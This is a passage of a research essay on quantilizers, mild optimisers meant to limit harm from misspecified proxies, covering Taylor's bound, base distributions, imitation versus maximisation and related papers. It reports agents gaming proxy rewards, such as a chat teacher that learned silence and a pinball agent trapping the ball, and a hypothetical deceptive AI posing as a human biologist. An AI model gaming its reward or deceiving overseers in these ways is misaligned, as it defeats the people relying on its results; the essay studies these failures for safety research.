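Underestimating k is much worse than overestimating it. If k is really 0.1 and the designers think it is 1, they set q to 0.5 and get a guaranteed value of 4.84, when they could have had 6.40. If k is really 1 and they think it is 0.1, they set q to 0.05 and get a guaranteed value of 8.4 − 20 = −11.60, when they could have had 3.04. Designers who are unsure of k should therefore use a high estimate, which gives a large q.

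It is easy to underestimate k by drawing actions from γ, examining what each would do, and averaging the errors. In the running example, all of k comes from plan E, which turns up on average once in 100 draws. An auditor who inspects 100 draws has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing E, and would then put k at zero and might conclude that maximising is safe. Seeing E twice would suggest that k is 2 and that the agent should simply imitate. For a catastrophe that people cause once in a million decisions, sampling is hopeless, and an estimate of k has to come from reasoning about what could go wrong.

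The error can also change once people know about the rule. A commenter on Carey's post gave the example of schools that pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which teachers can raise by teaching to the test. Carey replied that quantilizing is more like hiring at random from the teachers above some performance threshold. That works if the pool contains a fixed, finite amount of what Carey calls "counterfeit performance". If all the teachers exploit the measure as far as they can, the amount of counterfeit performance may have no limit, and an estimate of k made beforehand is no use.

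### How much protection this is

The bound on a quantilizer's expected harm is 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution γ, so the guarantee is weak when γ is dangerous. If people doing a task cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may cause it once in a thousand. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the disaster, and the mathematics requires a number for this but doesn't help choose it.

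The bound also limits only the average harm. With q = 0.5, the best setting for the five plans, the agent still takes E one time in 50, with a true utility of −90. The guaranteed value of 3.04 allows for this, but that doesn't help someone who needs every run to go well. One response is to remove E from γ, which requires knowing that E is the problem. Another is to count the harm as much larger. If E's hidden harm were 1,000, k would be 10, the guaranteed value would be below zero for every q, and the agent should do nothing.

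The proof covers a single draw from γ, so it applies to a long project if the agent draws the entire plan at once, but not if it quantilizes each step separately. As another reply to Altair points out, chaining 100 actions from the 99th percentile differs from picking a 99th-percentile policy. Two separate choices at q = 0.1 can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as under γ.

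## The base distribution: what it must satisfy and where it could come from

The usefulness of Taylor's bound depends on the base distribution γ. Demski and Garrabrant ask where "trusted" distributions come from, and how anyone would estimate the average error under one. They do see the appeal of letting designers trust a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it. If a large heap of apples contains one rotten apple, a random pick will very likely be sound. But designers have to know that only one is rotten, and a quantilizer picks only from the shiniest apples, which may include the rotten one.

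### What γ has to get right

The proof requires the base distribution γ to have a low expected hidden cost, which depends on how bad the disasters are as well as how rare they are. An action with a probability of one in a million and a hidden cost of a billion adds 1,000 to the expected cost.

Ordinary actions can also break the assumption if they have large side effects. MIRI notes that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly when the actions in γ tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half of a person's everyday choices eventually make the world 1,000 better and half make it 1,000 worse. The person does no harm on average. But if only the losses count as costs, γ has an expected cost of 500, and the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is 5,000, which is more than the 1,000 that the worst action could cost. The top tenth might consist entirely of harmful choices, and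 the agent would then cause harm without the benefits that used to offset it.

If every catastrophe has a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, Taylor's bound becomes a limit on the probability of catastrophe. If a plan drawn from γ is catastrophic with probability p, a plan drawn by the q-quantilizer is catastrophic with probability at most p/q.

| Chance of catastrophe under γ | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 | Limit at q = 0.001 |
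|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | none |

If designers think p is one in a million and set q to 0.01, they will expect a catastrophe at most once in 10,000 decisions. But if p is really one in 10,000, the limit is one in 100. An estimate of p that is 100 times too low makes the limit 100 times too low as well. Once p reaches q, every plan in the top fraction could be catastrophic.

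γ has to give useful actions enough probability for the agent to find them, so the designers can't simply make p tiny by choosing a γ that almost never does anything. If one plan in 1,000 is useful, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses a useful plan at most a tenth of the time. To choose one nearly every time, it needs a q of about 0.001, which raises the limit on the probability of catastrophe to 1,000p. More generally, if useful plans have a total probability of u, the agent needs a q of about u and the limit is about p/u, so catastrophes have to be much rarer under γ than useful plans.

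Finally, the agent has to sample from γ accurately. In practice it will usually sample from a learned approximation, which then determines p and u.

### Choosing evenly among all plans

The simplest base distribution γ is uniform, which gives every plan the same probability. A critic in a forum discussion argued that quantilizing must fail because human values are fragile, meaning nearly all possible futures lack most of what people care about. If someone ranked every possible arrangement of Earth's atoms from best to worst, even the top 1 per cent would mostly have little value.

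The respondent replied that γ is a distribution over actions, plans or policies, not over arrangements of atoms. Sampling from it is like a robot sending random commands to its motors, not like a robot intelligently steering the planet into a random state. The respondent added that γ should be tied to the region where the proxy is known to work, so that an action drawn from γ is very likely to keep the world within that region. This assumes that the agent's own actions are the main thing that could push the world out of it, which might be true if the agent were the only powerful AI in existence. The respondent didn't claim that these assumptions were entirely reasonable.

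This answers the objection to quantilizing, but it doesn't help the uniform distribution much. Random motor commands are fairly safe because they achieve almost nothing. Suppose the designers want a computer program that takes exactly 100 bits to write. A uniform draw finds it about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so q would have to be about 10⁻³⁰, and any harmful program of the same length would be just as likely as the useful one. If even one such harmful program scores well, the ratio p/u is at least 1.

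A uniform γ can work when the designers know that bad options are rare among the high-scoring ones. Everitt's randomising agent, for example, did well because false rewards were rare among the states of its environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* also uses a uniform distribution in its analysis of quantilizers. That choice is mathematically convenient, but designers who wanted a safe γ would have little reason to make it.

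Another suggestion from the forums is to weight each action by how little it would change the agent's ability to pursue other goals, which is a common measure of impact. High-impact actions would get little probability, and the designers wouldn't need a complicated model of human behaviour. The proposer argued that this improves on subtracting an impact penalty from the agent's reward because a quantilizer also searches mildly, which might avoid accidentally creating a second optimiser inside the system. But the designers have to trust their measure of impact, because any dangerous action it wrongly rates as low-impact gets as much probability as a harmless one.

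### Copying people

Taylor suggested basing γ on human actions. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer that could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. People trying to cure cancer don't do that, so the plan has very little probability under γ, however well it scores.

A base distribution γ copied from human behavior is about as safe as the people it copies, and only in the kinds of situation they were in. A record of how traders behave with ordinary accounts doesn't show how often they would take each action if they had 10,000 accounts, inside knowledge of every exchange's software and no need to sleep. An agent with those powers has options that no demonstrator had, so someone has to guess how often a person would take them. People who behave well may also behave differently once they can do a lot of damage.

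γ may also contain too little variety. A forum commenter pointed out that a very good model of a particular person might predict with near certainty what that person will do. If γ gives one plan a probability of 0.999999, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does anything else at most once in 100,000 decisions, so it practically imitates the person. A worse model gives γ more spread, but that spread reflects the model's ignorance rather than the range of things the person might sensibly do.

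One reply was that people don't choose many plans because they happened not to think of them, not because they considered and rejected them. A designer could therefore vary the model's starting conditions slightly and see how the predicted action changes. For example, the designer could reorder the options, make the simulated room a little warmer, or have the simulated person think of a random word beforehand. The respondent conceded that this can go wrong, since someone deciding whether to wear a jacket will choose worse if the model has the wrong temperature. The approach still seems sensible for many tasks, although each perturbation changes γ and designers would have to choose the perturbations separately for different domains.

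### Prompting a model of human text

A language model trained on human writing already provides a varied distribution. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn imagines giving such a model a task, telling it that it is a good person who wants to accomplish the task, and asking it to describe its plan. The agent would sample many of these plans and keep one of the best.

The prompt doesn't determine who the author is. The model might simulate someone who isn't good but believes they are, which would still fit the prompt. Asking for an extremely capable author gives better plans but also makes bad outcomes more likely. Jermyn gives the example of a biologist who invents something very beneficial that also happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn points out that this danger comes with giving people more capabilities, whether or not AI is involved.

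Sampling many times adds another danger, because the best outputs may come from unusual authors. A model could simulate an unlikely author such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good and brilliant human biologist. Suppose that one output in 100,000 comes from such an author and always scores near the top, while honest authors write a plan that good once in 10,000 outputs. Every 100,000 outputs then contain about 11 top plans, one of them deceptive. A quantilizer that keeps only the top plans picks the deceptive one about 9 per cent of the time.

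Jermyn concludes that quantilizing makes a generative model more dangerous about as fast as it makes it more powerful. A reader replied that, when the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering, quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't based on a generative model, not safer than the generative model itself. The same reader thought the statistical downside of filtering mattered less than the possibility that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with. That emphasis seems right, since the harm in the example above comes from the one author in 100,000 who should not have been in the training distribution.

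Another reader suggested raising γ's quality gradually, by feeding the model's outputs back into its training data and always asking only for work that is good by the standards of the latest data. The model would then never have to simulate the world's best biologist on their best day. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden switch from human-like authors to machine-like ones, but he didn't find it very comforting, because a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

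### What imitators get wrong about rare actions

A model trained only on trustworthy people may still not be trustworthy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a careful imitator in a new situation must give some probability to actions that the people it copies would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. An optimiser can then seek out those actions.

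Ordinary training does little to prevent this. It penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to something people did, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to something they never do. If the model gives such an action one chance in a million, its average loss rises by only about a millionth of a nat (a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). A 0.01-quantilizer could then take the action once in 10,000 decisions. That is 100 times the model's probability, which is within the permitted limit. But people never take the action, so the ratio to their probability is infinite, and Taylor's bound gives no protection relative to what people do.

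The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which predicts by considering every computable explanation of the data and halving an explanation's initial weight for each extra bit of program it needs. For any program that predicts people well, a longer program can make the same predictions until something unprecedented happens, and from then on predict whatever actions earn the agent the most reward. If the switch takes Δ extra bits, the longer program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Data from before the event cannot reduce this ratio, because both programs predict that data equally well.

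An agent could therefore wait for a simple event that has never happened before, then pursue its reward while staying fairly close to the imitator. More data covers some of these events, but slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

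How much this threatens a quantilizer depends on Δ. If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a million, and a quantilizer choosing whole policies with q = 0.01 could raise that to one in 10,000. But the longer program has to contain a search for good policies, a description of the reward and a description of the event. If that takes 200 bits, the probability is about 10⁻⁶⁰, and a quantilizer that works by sampling will never draw it. The theorem is more worrying for agents that search directly for high reward and are allowed to depart far from the imitator.

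The experiment in the paper suggests that some bad behaviour is much easier to reach. Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The language model Mixtral served as both the student and the imitator. The agent had a fixed budget for its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and the agent received that score repeatedly. With 10 nats, it did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 judged Mixtral's own teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 per cent of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 per cent.

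A quantilizer over whole conversations with q = 1/22,026 would stay within the 10-nat budget, since e¹⁰ is about 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This guess is plausible, but it isn't a measurement. If it is right, Mixtral is more likely than people are to produce this behaviour, though a silent teacher is a mild failure. Cohen and colleagues also say that the experiment doesn't test their claim that policies earning nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple. It does show an optimiser using a small budget to shift a model towards a simple behaviour that people would find strange.

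*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) gives further reason to expect errors in the tail. It studies a simplified model that generates tokens it has seen in training, including ones it has seen only once. Because language has a heavy tail, a larger dataset brings in new rare items as fast as the model learns the old ones, so the chance of generating a rare item falls only slowly as the dataset grows. If an action appears once in a million training examples, that isn't enough data to determine whether people take it once in 300,000 decisions or once in 10 million. If the action is catastrophic, that uncertainty carries over directly to p.

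Small errors can also accumulate when an imitator acts many times in a row. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves lower bounds on the resulting cost, using costs that are always zero on the expert's own trajectories. The paper also proves versions of these bounds that don't depend on a few very rare disasters, so an imitator can do worse than its teacher in ordinary runs as well as in rare ones.

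### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of models that still explain the person's behaviour reasonably well, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
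| Buy | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Corner the market | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ask a human | – | – | 0.10 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.90, so with the remaining probability of 0.10, the imitator asks the person what to do. As long as the true model of the person is in the set, no action gets a higher probability than the person would give it. The true model stays in the set with high probability if the designers included it at the start and set the threshold for dropping models low enough.

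Cohen and colleagues use this with a limit on KL divergence, but it would also suit a quantilizer. If γ gives no action a higher probability than the person does, the quantilizer's cap of γ(a)/q is at most 1/q times the person's probability. Taylor's bound then holds relative to the person, and the quantilizer gives no probability to actions that the person would never take.

The imitator might ask for help very often early on, and in the extreme case its models might disagree so much that it never acts on its own. An earlier result by Cohen and two co-authors is encouraging, because it shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so the imitator can't go on asking 1 per cent of the time forever. The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the imitator for realistic models. Using an ensemble of neural networks as the set of models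 might be a step in the right direction, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant explanations.

### Measuring the tail

Designers could instead measure how often their learned γ produces a catastrophic plan. The agent samples from the model, so the model's rate is the one that matters, whatever people would have done. With plain sampling, an auditor needs about three million draws without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that plain sampling can't feasibly measure probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, yet a widely used model will eventually produce events that rare.

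Several groups worked on faster methods in 2026. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that produces harmful outputs more often, samples from that version, and then corrects for the change. If a tenth of the unsafe version's outputs are harmful, and each of them is 100,000 times less likely under the original model, the original produces harmful outputs about once in a million. A few hundred samples could be enough for an estimate, but the estimate will leave out any kind of harm the unsafe version never produces.

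The method in *Estimating Rare Events* splits a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. Six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, given the step before, make a one-in-a-million event. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but keep shifting effort towards partial outputs that look more likely to end in the event, judging by the model's internal representations. Training a separate network to judge this would be hard because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains, an event of probability μ occurs only about once in 1/μ ordinary runs, which leaves very few examples to learn from.

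These methods could greatly improve the estimate of p for harms that somebody can describe and a test can detect. A quantilizer's designers also worry about harms that nobody thought of. If they could write a reliable test for every catastrophe, they could simply have the agent reject any plan the test flagged.

### Asking less of γ

Taylor's paper also describes "targeted impact", which would relax the requirement on γ. According to MIRI, the designers require the quantilizer to have low impact only within a restricted domain they specify. This might bring a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximising without a proportional rise in the downsides.

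Jermyn could not follow the argument. Its final condition looked exactly the same as the one for ordinary quantilizing and seemed to give the same algorithm, so Jermyn could not see where the improvement came from and asked readers to explain.

On one reading that would fit both accounts, the rule stays the same and only the definition of cost changes. Suppose an agent designs a vaccine factory, and the designers count only damage to the local water supply as a cost. They then need γ to contain few plans that poison the water, but its plans can have large effects on the supply of vaccines. If one plan in a million under γ poisons the water, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000 decisions, with no limit on how productive the factory can be. The proof still holds, but it doesn't limit harm outside the chosen domain. The designers would therefore have to know in advance where the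 danger was, and quantilizers were attractive largely because they didn't require that knowledge.

### Letting the system improve its own γ

Abram Demski proposed that the system could help specify its own base distribution. Demski introduced the idea in the 2018 LessWrong post *Stable Pointers to Value III*, gave it a formal model in *Learning Normativity* (2020), and revised that model later the same year in *Recursive Quantilizers II*.

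The revised scheme quantilizes over question-answering systems. People can ask such a system ordinary questions, or ask it for a safe distribution over question-answering systems or a rule for scoring them. Humans supply the first distribution and scoring rule, and quantilizing with these produces a new distribution over systems. The next round draws two systems from it independently, takes a scoring rule from one and a safe distribution from the other, and quantilizes again. This continues until another round makes no difference. No system scores itself, because the scoring rule applied to it comes from a system in a separate branch of the process.

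The aim is to let the system correct human feedback without being able to ignore it. The first round applies feedback literally and rules out any system that does what people have marked as bad. In later rounds, the system can work out what people meant and discount their mistakes. The full process would need unlimited computing power, so Demski suggests training a model after every round to approximate the result with less computation.

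Demski already suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. Each round multiplies the bound on catastrophe by 1/q. With q = 0.1 and an initial chance of one in a million, the bound reaches 1 after six rounds and gives no protection. A better bound might be provable if each round made the next one's γ safer. For instance, if every round carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below twice the risk of the first round. Demski saw no clear way to show that the improvement would be large enough.

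The other worry is that randomness accumulates. A poor scoring rule selects a poor system, which proposes a poor scoring rule or distribution for the next round, and nothing in the process corrects this. Demski also argues that for every system that fits the human data well and leads towards human values, there may be many others that fit less well but lead just as coherently towards different values. The probability of catastrophe under γ would then be higher than q, the small fraction that the process needs to find a good system. Bad options would outnumber useful ones, which is also why the uniform distribution fails.

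Demski mainly suggests repairing the scheme by drawing only systems close to one people already trust. The scheme would then assume that catastrophic changes are rare among small changes, which is much easier to believe. But someone has to define "close", and a system might give almost the same answers as its predecessor while recommending a slightly different scoring rule that later leads to a disastrous one. Demski also suggests stopping unless each new system is better than the last in several respects, including a much lower chance of catastrophe. Earlier systems would have to judge that chance, and one bad judgement could be catastrophic.

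Demski left these repairs as sketches, and the later titles in *Pointing at Normativity*, the series that includes the post, refer to other topics such as meaning, agency and feedback. A commenter on the post preferred a less ambitious approach, in which the system would fall back on a safe policy whenever it was outside a list of approved situations, and people would lengthen the list over time. If the list was too short, the system would fail at its task, and people could see that and fix it.

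## When imitation or maximisation does better than quantilizing

Real proxies overrate some actions and underrate others, but Taylor's guarantee assumes that the proxy never underrates an action. Suppose the stock trader's research into companies sometimes exposes a fraud. This is worth an average of 5 per morning of research to everyone else but earns the trader nothing, so the proxy leaves it out. The trader researches companies on 30 per cent of mornings, so the benefit averages 1.5 per morning overall. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never researches companies, because that plan falls below its cut-off. The benefit is then lost, and the loss doesn't affect the proxy score.

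### Carey's three cases

Carey splits true utility V into the proxy U, which the agent can see, and a hidden reward, V − U, which it can't. The hidden reward is the hidden cost with its sign reversed, so a positive value is a benefit. The designers know that it averages at least −k under the base distribution γ, and they may also know an upper or lower limit on its value for any single action. As before, an adversary picks the worst hidden reward that fits what the designers know. Carey calls this a robust reward problem, and the best rule for it depends on the limits for single actions.

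| Limit on any action's hidden reward | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never above b | Quantilizer, with a suitable q | E[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −L | Maximiser or imitator, whichever guarantees more | Highest U − L, or γ's mean U − k |
| None | Imitator | γ's mean U − k |

Taylor's original setting is the top row with b = 0. The bound for larger b follows from the same cost argument. If no hidden reward exceeds b, then b minus the hidden reward is never negative, so it can stand in for a hidden cost. Its average is at most b + k under γ, and therefore at most (b + k)/q under the quantilizer. Rearranging gives

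expected hidden reward ≥ b − (b + k)/q = −k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

With k = 1, the guarantees are as follows.

| Largest hidden benefit b | Imitator | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | −10 | −100 |
| 1 | −1 | −3 | −19 | −199 |
| 10 | −1 | −12 | −100 | −1,090 |

The earlier example of five plans, A to E, illustrates where the −100 comes from. The adversary gives A, B, C and D a hidden benefit of 10 each and E a hidden harm of 1,090. The average under γ is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,090 = −1, which is consistent with what the designers know. But a 0.1-quantilizer picks E a tenth of the time, so its average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,090 = −100.

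The benefits are a problem here because they conceal harm. The designers think that ordinary behaviour does 1 unit of hidden harm, when it does 10.9 units of harm and 9.9 of good. They would avoid this problem if they knew the average size of the error, counting mistakes in both directions, as in Taylor's 2016 version of the guarantee. That average is 20.8 in this example, and the guarantee for k = 20.8 already allows for a loss of 208. But the net figure of 1 is much easier to learn, and it is all an auditor learns by comparing the total results people were supposed to get with the total they got.

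Small hidden benefits can change which rule is best. A possible benefit of b has the same effect on the choice of q as raising k by b. For the five plans, imitation is best once k + b exceeds 1.52, the difference between γ's average score of 3.52 and the lowest score, 2. With k = 1, the best setting is q = 0.5 when hidden benefits are impossible, but imitation is best once b exceeds 0.52.

Now suppose the designers can limit the harm but not the benefits, perhaps because the trading agent controls only a small test account. If no plan's hidden harm can exceed 5, a maximiser that takes E is guaranteed 10 − 5 = 5, and an imitator is guaranteed 2.52. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 never takes A, so the adversary can give A a hidden benefit of 3 and every other plan a hidden harm of 5. The average under γ is still −1, but the quantilizer incurs the full harm every time and gets 5.04 − 5 = 0.04. The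 maximiser can incur the same harm, but its plan scores 10 rather than 5.04. Carey proves that no rule can guarantee more than the better of the maximiser and the imitator. For these plans, the maximiser is better if the worst possible harm is below 7.48.

This result depends on hidden benefits having no upper limit. If hidden benefits are impossible and no harm can exceed 50, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 guarantees 3.04, compared with 2.52 for the imitator and −40 for the maximiser. So designers who can limit the hidden reward in both directions may still do best by quantilizing. But in *When to use quantilization*, Carey calls such limits unrealistic in general, because the actions of people and AIs can bring astronomical benefits or harms.

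If nothing limits the adversary, every rule except imitation can lose without bound. Any departure from γ makes some action more likely and another less likely. The adversary can give the more likely action a hidden harm and the less likely one a hidden benefit, chosen to cancel under γ, and then scale both up. For example, suppose A has a hidden benefit of 2,000 and E a hidden harm of 100,000. These cancel for an imitator, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 drops A, takes E one time in 50, and loses 2,000 on average. Multiplying both numbers by a thousand makes the loss two million.

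This argument proves too much, because it also applies to a quantilizer with q = 0.99 and to an employer who hires traders slightly better than average. Few people would give up on hiring for that reason. The theorem matters if there is a particular reason to think the agent would cut off large unseen benefits or do more of something that causes large unseen harm.

Imitation can also do better when there are no hidden benefits, if the proxy badly overrates something people already do often. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example where outputs drawn from the base distribution have an average true reward of 0.3085. With one proxy, selecting high-scoring outputs raises the true reward to about 0.680, but stronger selection then lowers it towards 0.100. With another, the largest overestimate falls on an output that is already common, and selection lowers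 the true reward from the start. The largest error is 0.9 for both proxies, so the designers could not have used its size to tell which situation they were in.

### Butterfly effects

The distant results of ordinary actions, which Taylor calls butterfly effects, are one example of hidden benefits. If half of a person's choices eventually make the world 1,000 units better and half make it 1,000 units worse, a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits.

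Whether this happens depends on how the proxy's ranking relates to the distant effects. If the ranking is unrelated to which choices are harmful, the top tenth contains the same mixture and the effects still cancel. If 55 per cent of the top tenth are harmful, the agent does 100 units of harm per action on average, which could easily outweigh its gain in proxy score.

An agent that can't foresee these effects has no obvious way to select for the harmful ones. Taylor was worried about a superintelligence that could foresee them. If it ranks actions by expected U over the long run, it will favour whichever distant effects raise U, including those that lower V. The worry therefore grows as the agent gets better at prediction, and it applies much less to an agent whose proxy covers only the next few minutes.

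Carey thinks that, because of butterfly effects, the case without limits is the right model for a fully general, autonomous agent. Carey finds some consolation in the fact that imitation is still safe in theory, and suggests work on systems that imitate human reasoning. Examples are emulations of human brains and factored cognition, which breaks a hard question into small pieces that people could answer. The disadvantage is that these systems would mostly be faster than people rather than better at thinking.

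Carey leaves open whether quantilizing would work for narrower tasks. It could if a modest improvement on human performance is enough, and if people have put everything important into either the proxy or their demonstrations. Better proxy scores must also be worth the risk of departing from γ, and the agent must not make huge unseen benefits rarer. The last condition seems the hardest to check, because nobody has noticed the benefits it concerns.

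### Three games with altered rewards

Carey tested quantilizers on three standard tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of environments for training agents, after changing the rewards so that the proxy differed from the true goal.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy utility | True utility | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for every step taken | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
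| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time survived plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for keeping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

The experimenter produced the Mountain Car demonstrations by playing by hand. Carey and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper runs in about four hours, and the pinball games came from an existing dataset of human play. For each task, Carey trained an imitator on all the demonstrations and quantilizers on the best half, quarter, tenth and hundredth, ranked by proxy utility. Carey also trained a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, to maximise the proxy. The comparison used five training runs with different random seeds.

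The maximisers got high proxy scores and low true scores on all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on true utility. This isn't very surprising, since Carey picked proxies that could be gamed. The low true scores still seem to come from the proxies rather than the learning method. For Mountain Car, Carey chose a method that performed well when given the true reward, after finding that a more complex one got stuck even with that reward.

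Imitation was much harder to beat. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator. Larger values of q made little difference in Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. These results are less favourable than Carey's abstract, which reports that quantilizing outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

The theory suggests a different order. Of the three environments, quantilizing has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score, so the hidden reward never exceeds zero. Carey set no limit on the hidden reward in either direction in Mountain Car and Hopper, so only imitation has a guarantee there.

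Part of the explanation is that the guarantee only limits how badly a quantilizer can do, and doesn't promise that it will beat an imitator on a particular task. The guarantee also applies to the exact rule, which the pinball agents don't seem to have followed closely. Under that rule, a smaller q never lowers the average proxy score and normally raises it. Carey found no clear trend in the pinball results as q fell, so the agents seem to have failed at quantilizing before the proxy's errors had much chance to matter. This isn't surprising, since so few pinball recordings were left at small q.

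Luck may have made this worse. The theory ranks actions by their expected proxy utility, but Carey ranked recorded games by the scores players actually got. Some pinball games score highly because the ball happens to bounce well, and copying the player's moves won't reproduce that. This is a guess, but it would explain why selecting the best games raised the score so little.

Hopper had two advantages over Mountain Car. Its best hundredth contained about 38 runs rather than nine, and forward lean was correlated with true performance among the human demonstrations. Selecting for lean therefore selected better runs, although a maximiser that pushed lean to an extreme fell over. The worst-case theorem does not account for this correlation, because its adversary can always choose a hidden reward that breaks it. In Mountain Car, a car that lingers on the right-hand slope can score higher on the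 proxy than one that finishes quickly, so the proxy may have selected some of the slower runs.

Carey concludes that quantilizing may help in practice in many cases the theory doesn't cover, especially where the proxy is close to the true goal. The Hopper result supports this, but it is only one clear win, at one of four settings. The experiments are better evidence that quantilizing needs plenty of demonstrations and a proxy that is informative about the better ones.

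### Cutting off the top

Dropping the highest-scoring plans as well as the low-scoring ones weakens the worst-case guarantee, but it may suit designers who suspect that the proxy's errors are at the very top of the ranking. *Would it help to cut off the top few percent*, an answer on the public Q&A site AISafety.info, calls this a potentially good idea with no provable guarantee. Proving that it helps would probably require many extra assumptions about the utility function or the actions.

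For the five plans, the extra assumption can be quite weak. At q = 0.1, dropping E lowers the mean proxy score by 0.40. Suppose the hidden harm averages 1 under γ and is all on either E or D. Dropping E then reduces the expected harm by 10 if the harm is on E and makes no difference to it if the harm is on D. So dropping E is better on average if the designers think there is more than a 4 per cent chance that the harm is on E. Anyone who takes extremal Goodhart seriously should put the chance well above that, but the worst-case guarantee does not depend on such beliefs.

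Excluding the very top options would sometimes make almost no difference. *AISC team report*, published in June 2023 by a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, considers options described by many numerical settings, with a loss that grows as the square of the distance from the best option. If γ is roughly uniform near the best option, nearly all the options that pass a quantilizer's threshold only just pass it, so the agent rarely picks from the very top. With 100 settings, for instance, only about 0.5 per cent of the options that pass have a loss at least 10 per cent below the threshold. The team notes that it isn't clear whether real actions have this geometry.

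The team mainly asked what an agent would have to know, or not know, for maximising expected utility to be a mistake. It is never a mistake for an agent with correct beliefs about how the proxy goes wrong. Such an agent should maximise the expected true utility given the proxy score, instead of the score itself.

When the size of the error varies between actions, those with middling proxy scores can be better than those with very high ones. In one of the team's examples, true utilities are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Each action's error follows a bell curve centred on zero, whose width varies at random between actions and averages about 3.3. A modest score may well come from an action with a small error, but a very high score must be almost all error. Expected true utility is therefore highest for proxy scores quite close to zero and falls back to the overall average for extreme ones.

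How well maximising works depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. If they are light-tailed, true utility can keep rising with the proxy score, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) found when picking the best of up to 65,536 samples. If there are several sources of error, a pattern called "Goodhart's rollercoaster" can occur, in which expected true utility rises and falls repeatedly as the proxy score rises. Excluding the highest-scoring plans wouldn't avoid the dips in the middle.

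Real agents, however, only have estimates of the correct beliefs. An agent that maximises expected utility under estimated beliefs is still maximising a proxy, and tends to choose actions it overrates. Adding beliefs about how wrong those beliefs are doesn't solve the problem, because the added beliefs are estimates too. The team simulated a mixture of safe actions, for which the proxy was informative, and unsafe actions, for which it was nearly useless. Maximising under estimated beliefs still led to Goodhart's law because of the unsafe actions. The team took this as a reason to consider rules such as quantilizing for agents with imperfect beliefs, but had not yet finished testing them.

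### Setting q from the proxy's quality

Choosing q by hand is risky. Demski and Garrabrant compare q to a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it but also raises the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In January 2023, Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposed calculating the strength of selection from how reliable the proxy has proved to be. Gillen objects to the usual way of choosing q because designers don't know the cost function or how much cost would be too much.

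Gillen's agent gives each plan a probability distribution over its true utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than a single score. Designers test these distributions on ordinary plans drawn from γ whose true utility they know. The loss on a plan is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the agent gave to the true utility, so it is large when the agent was confident and wrong. The designers need an upper limit, B, on the average loss under γ. They can get one by holding back some labelled plans from training, measuring the loss on those, and adding a margin for sampling error.

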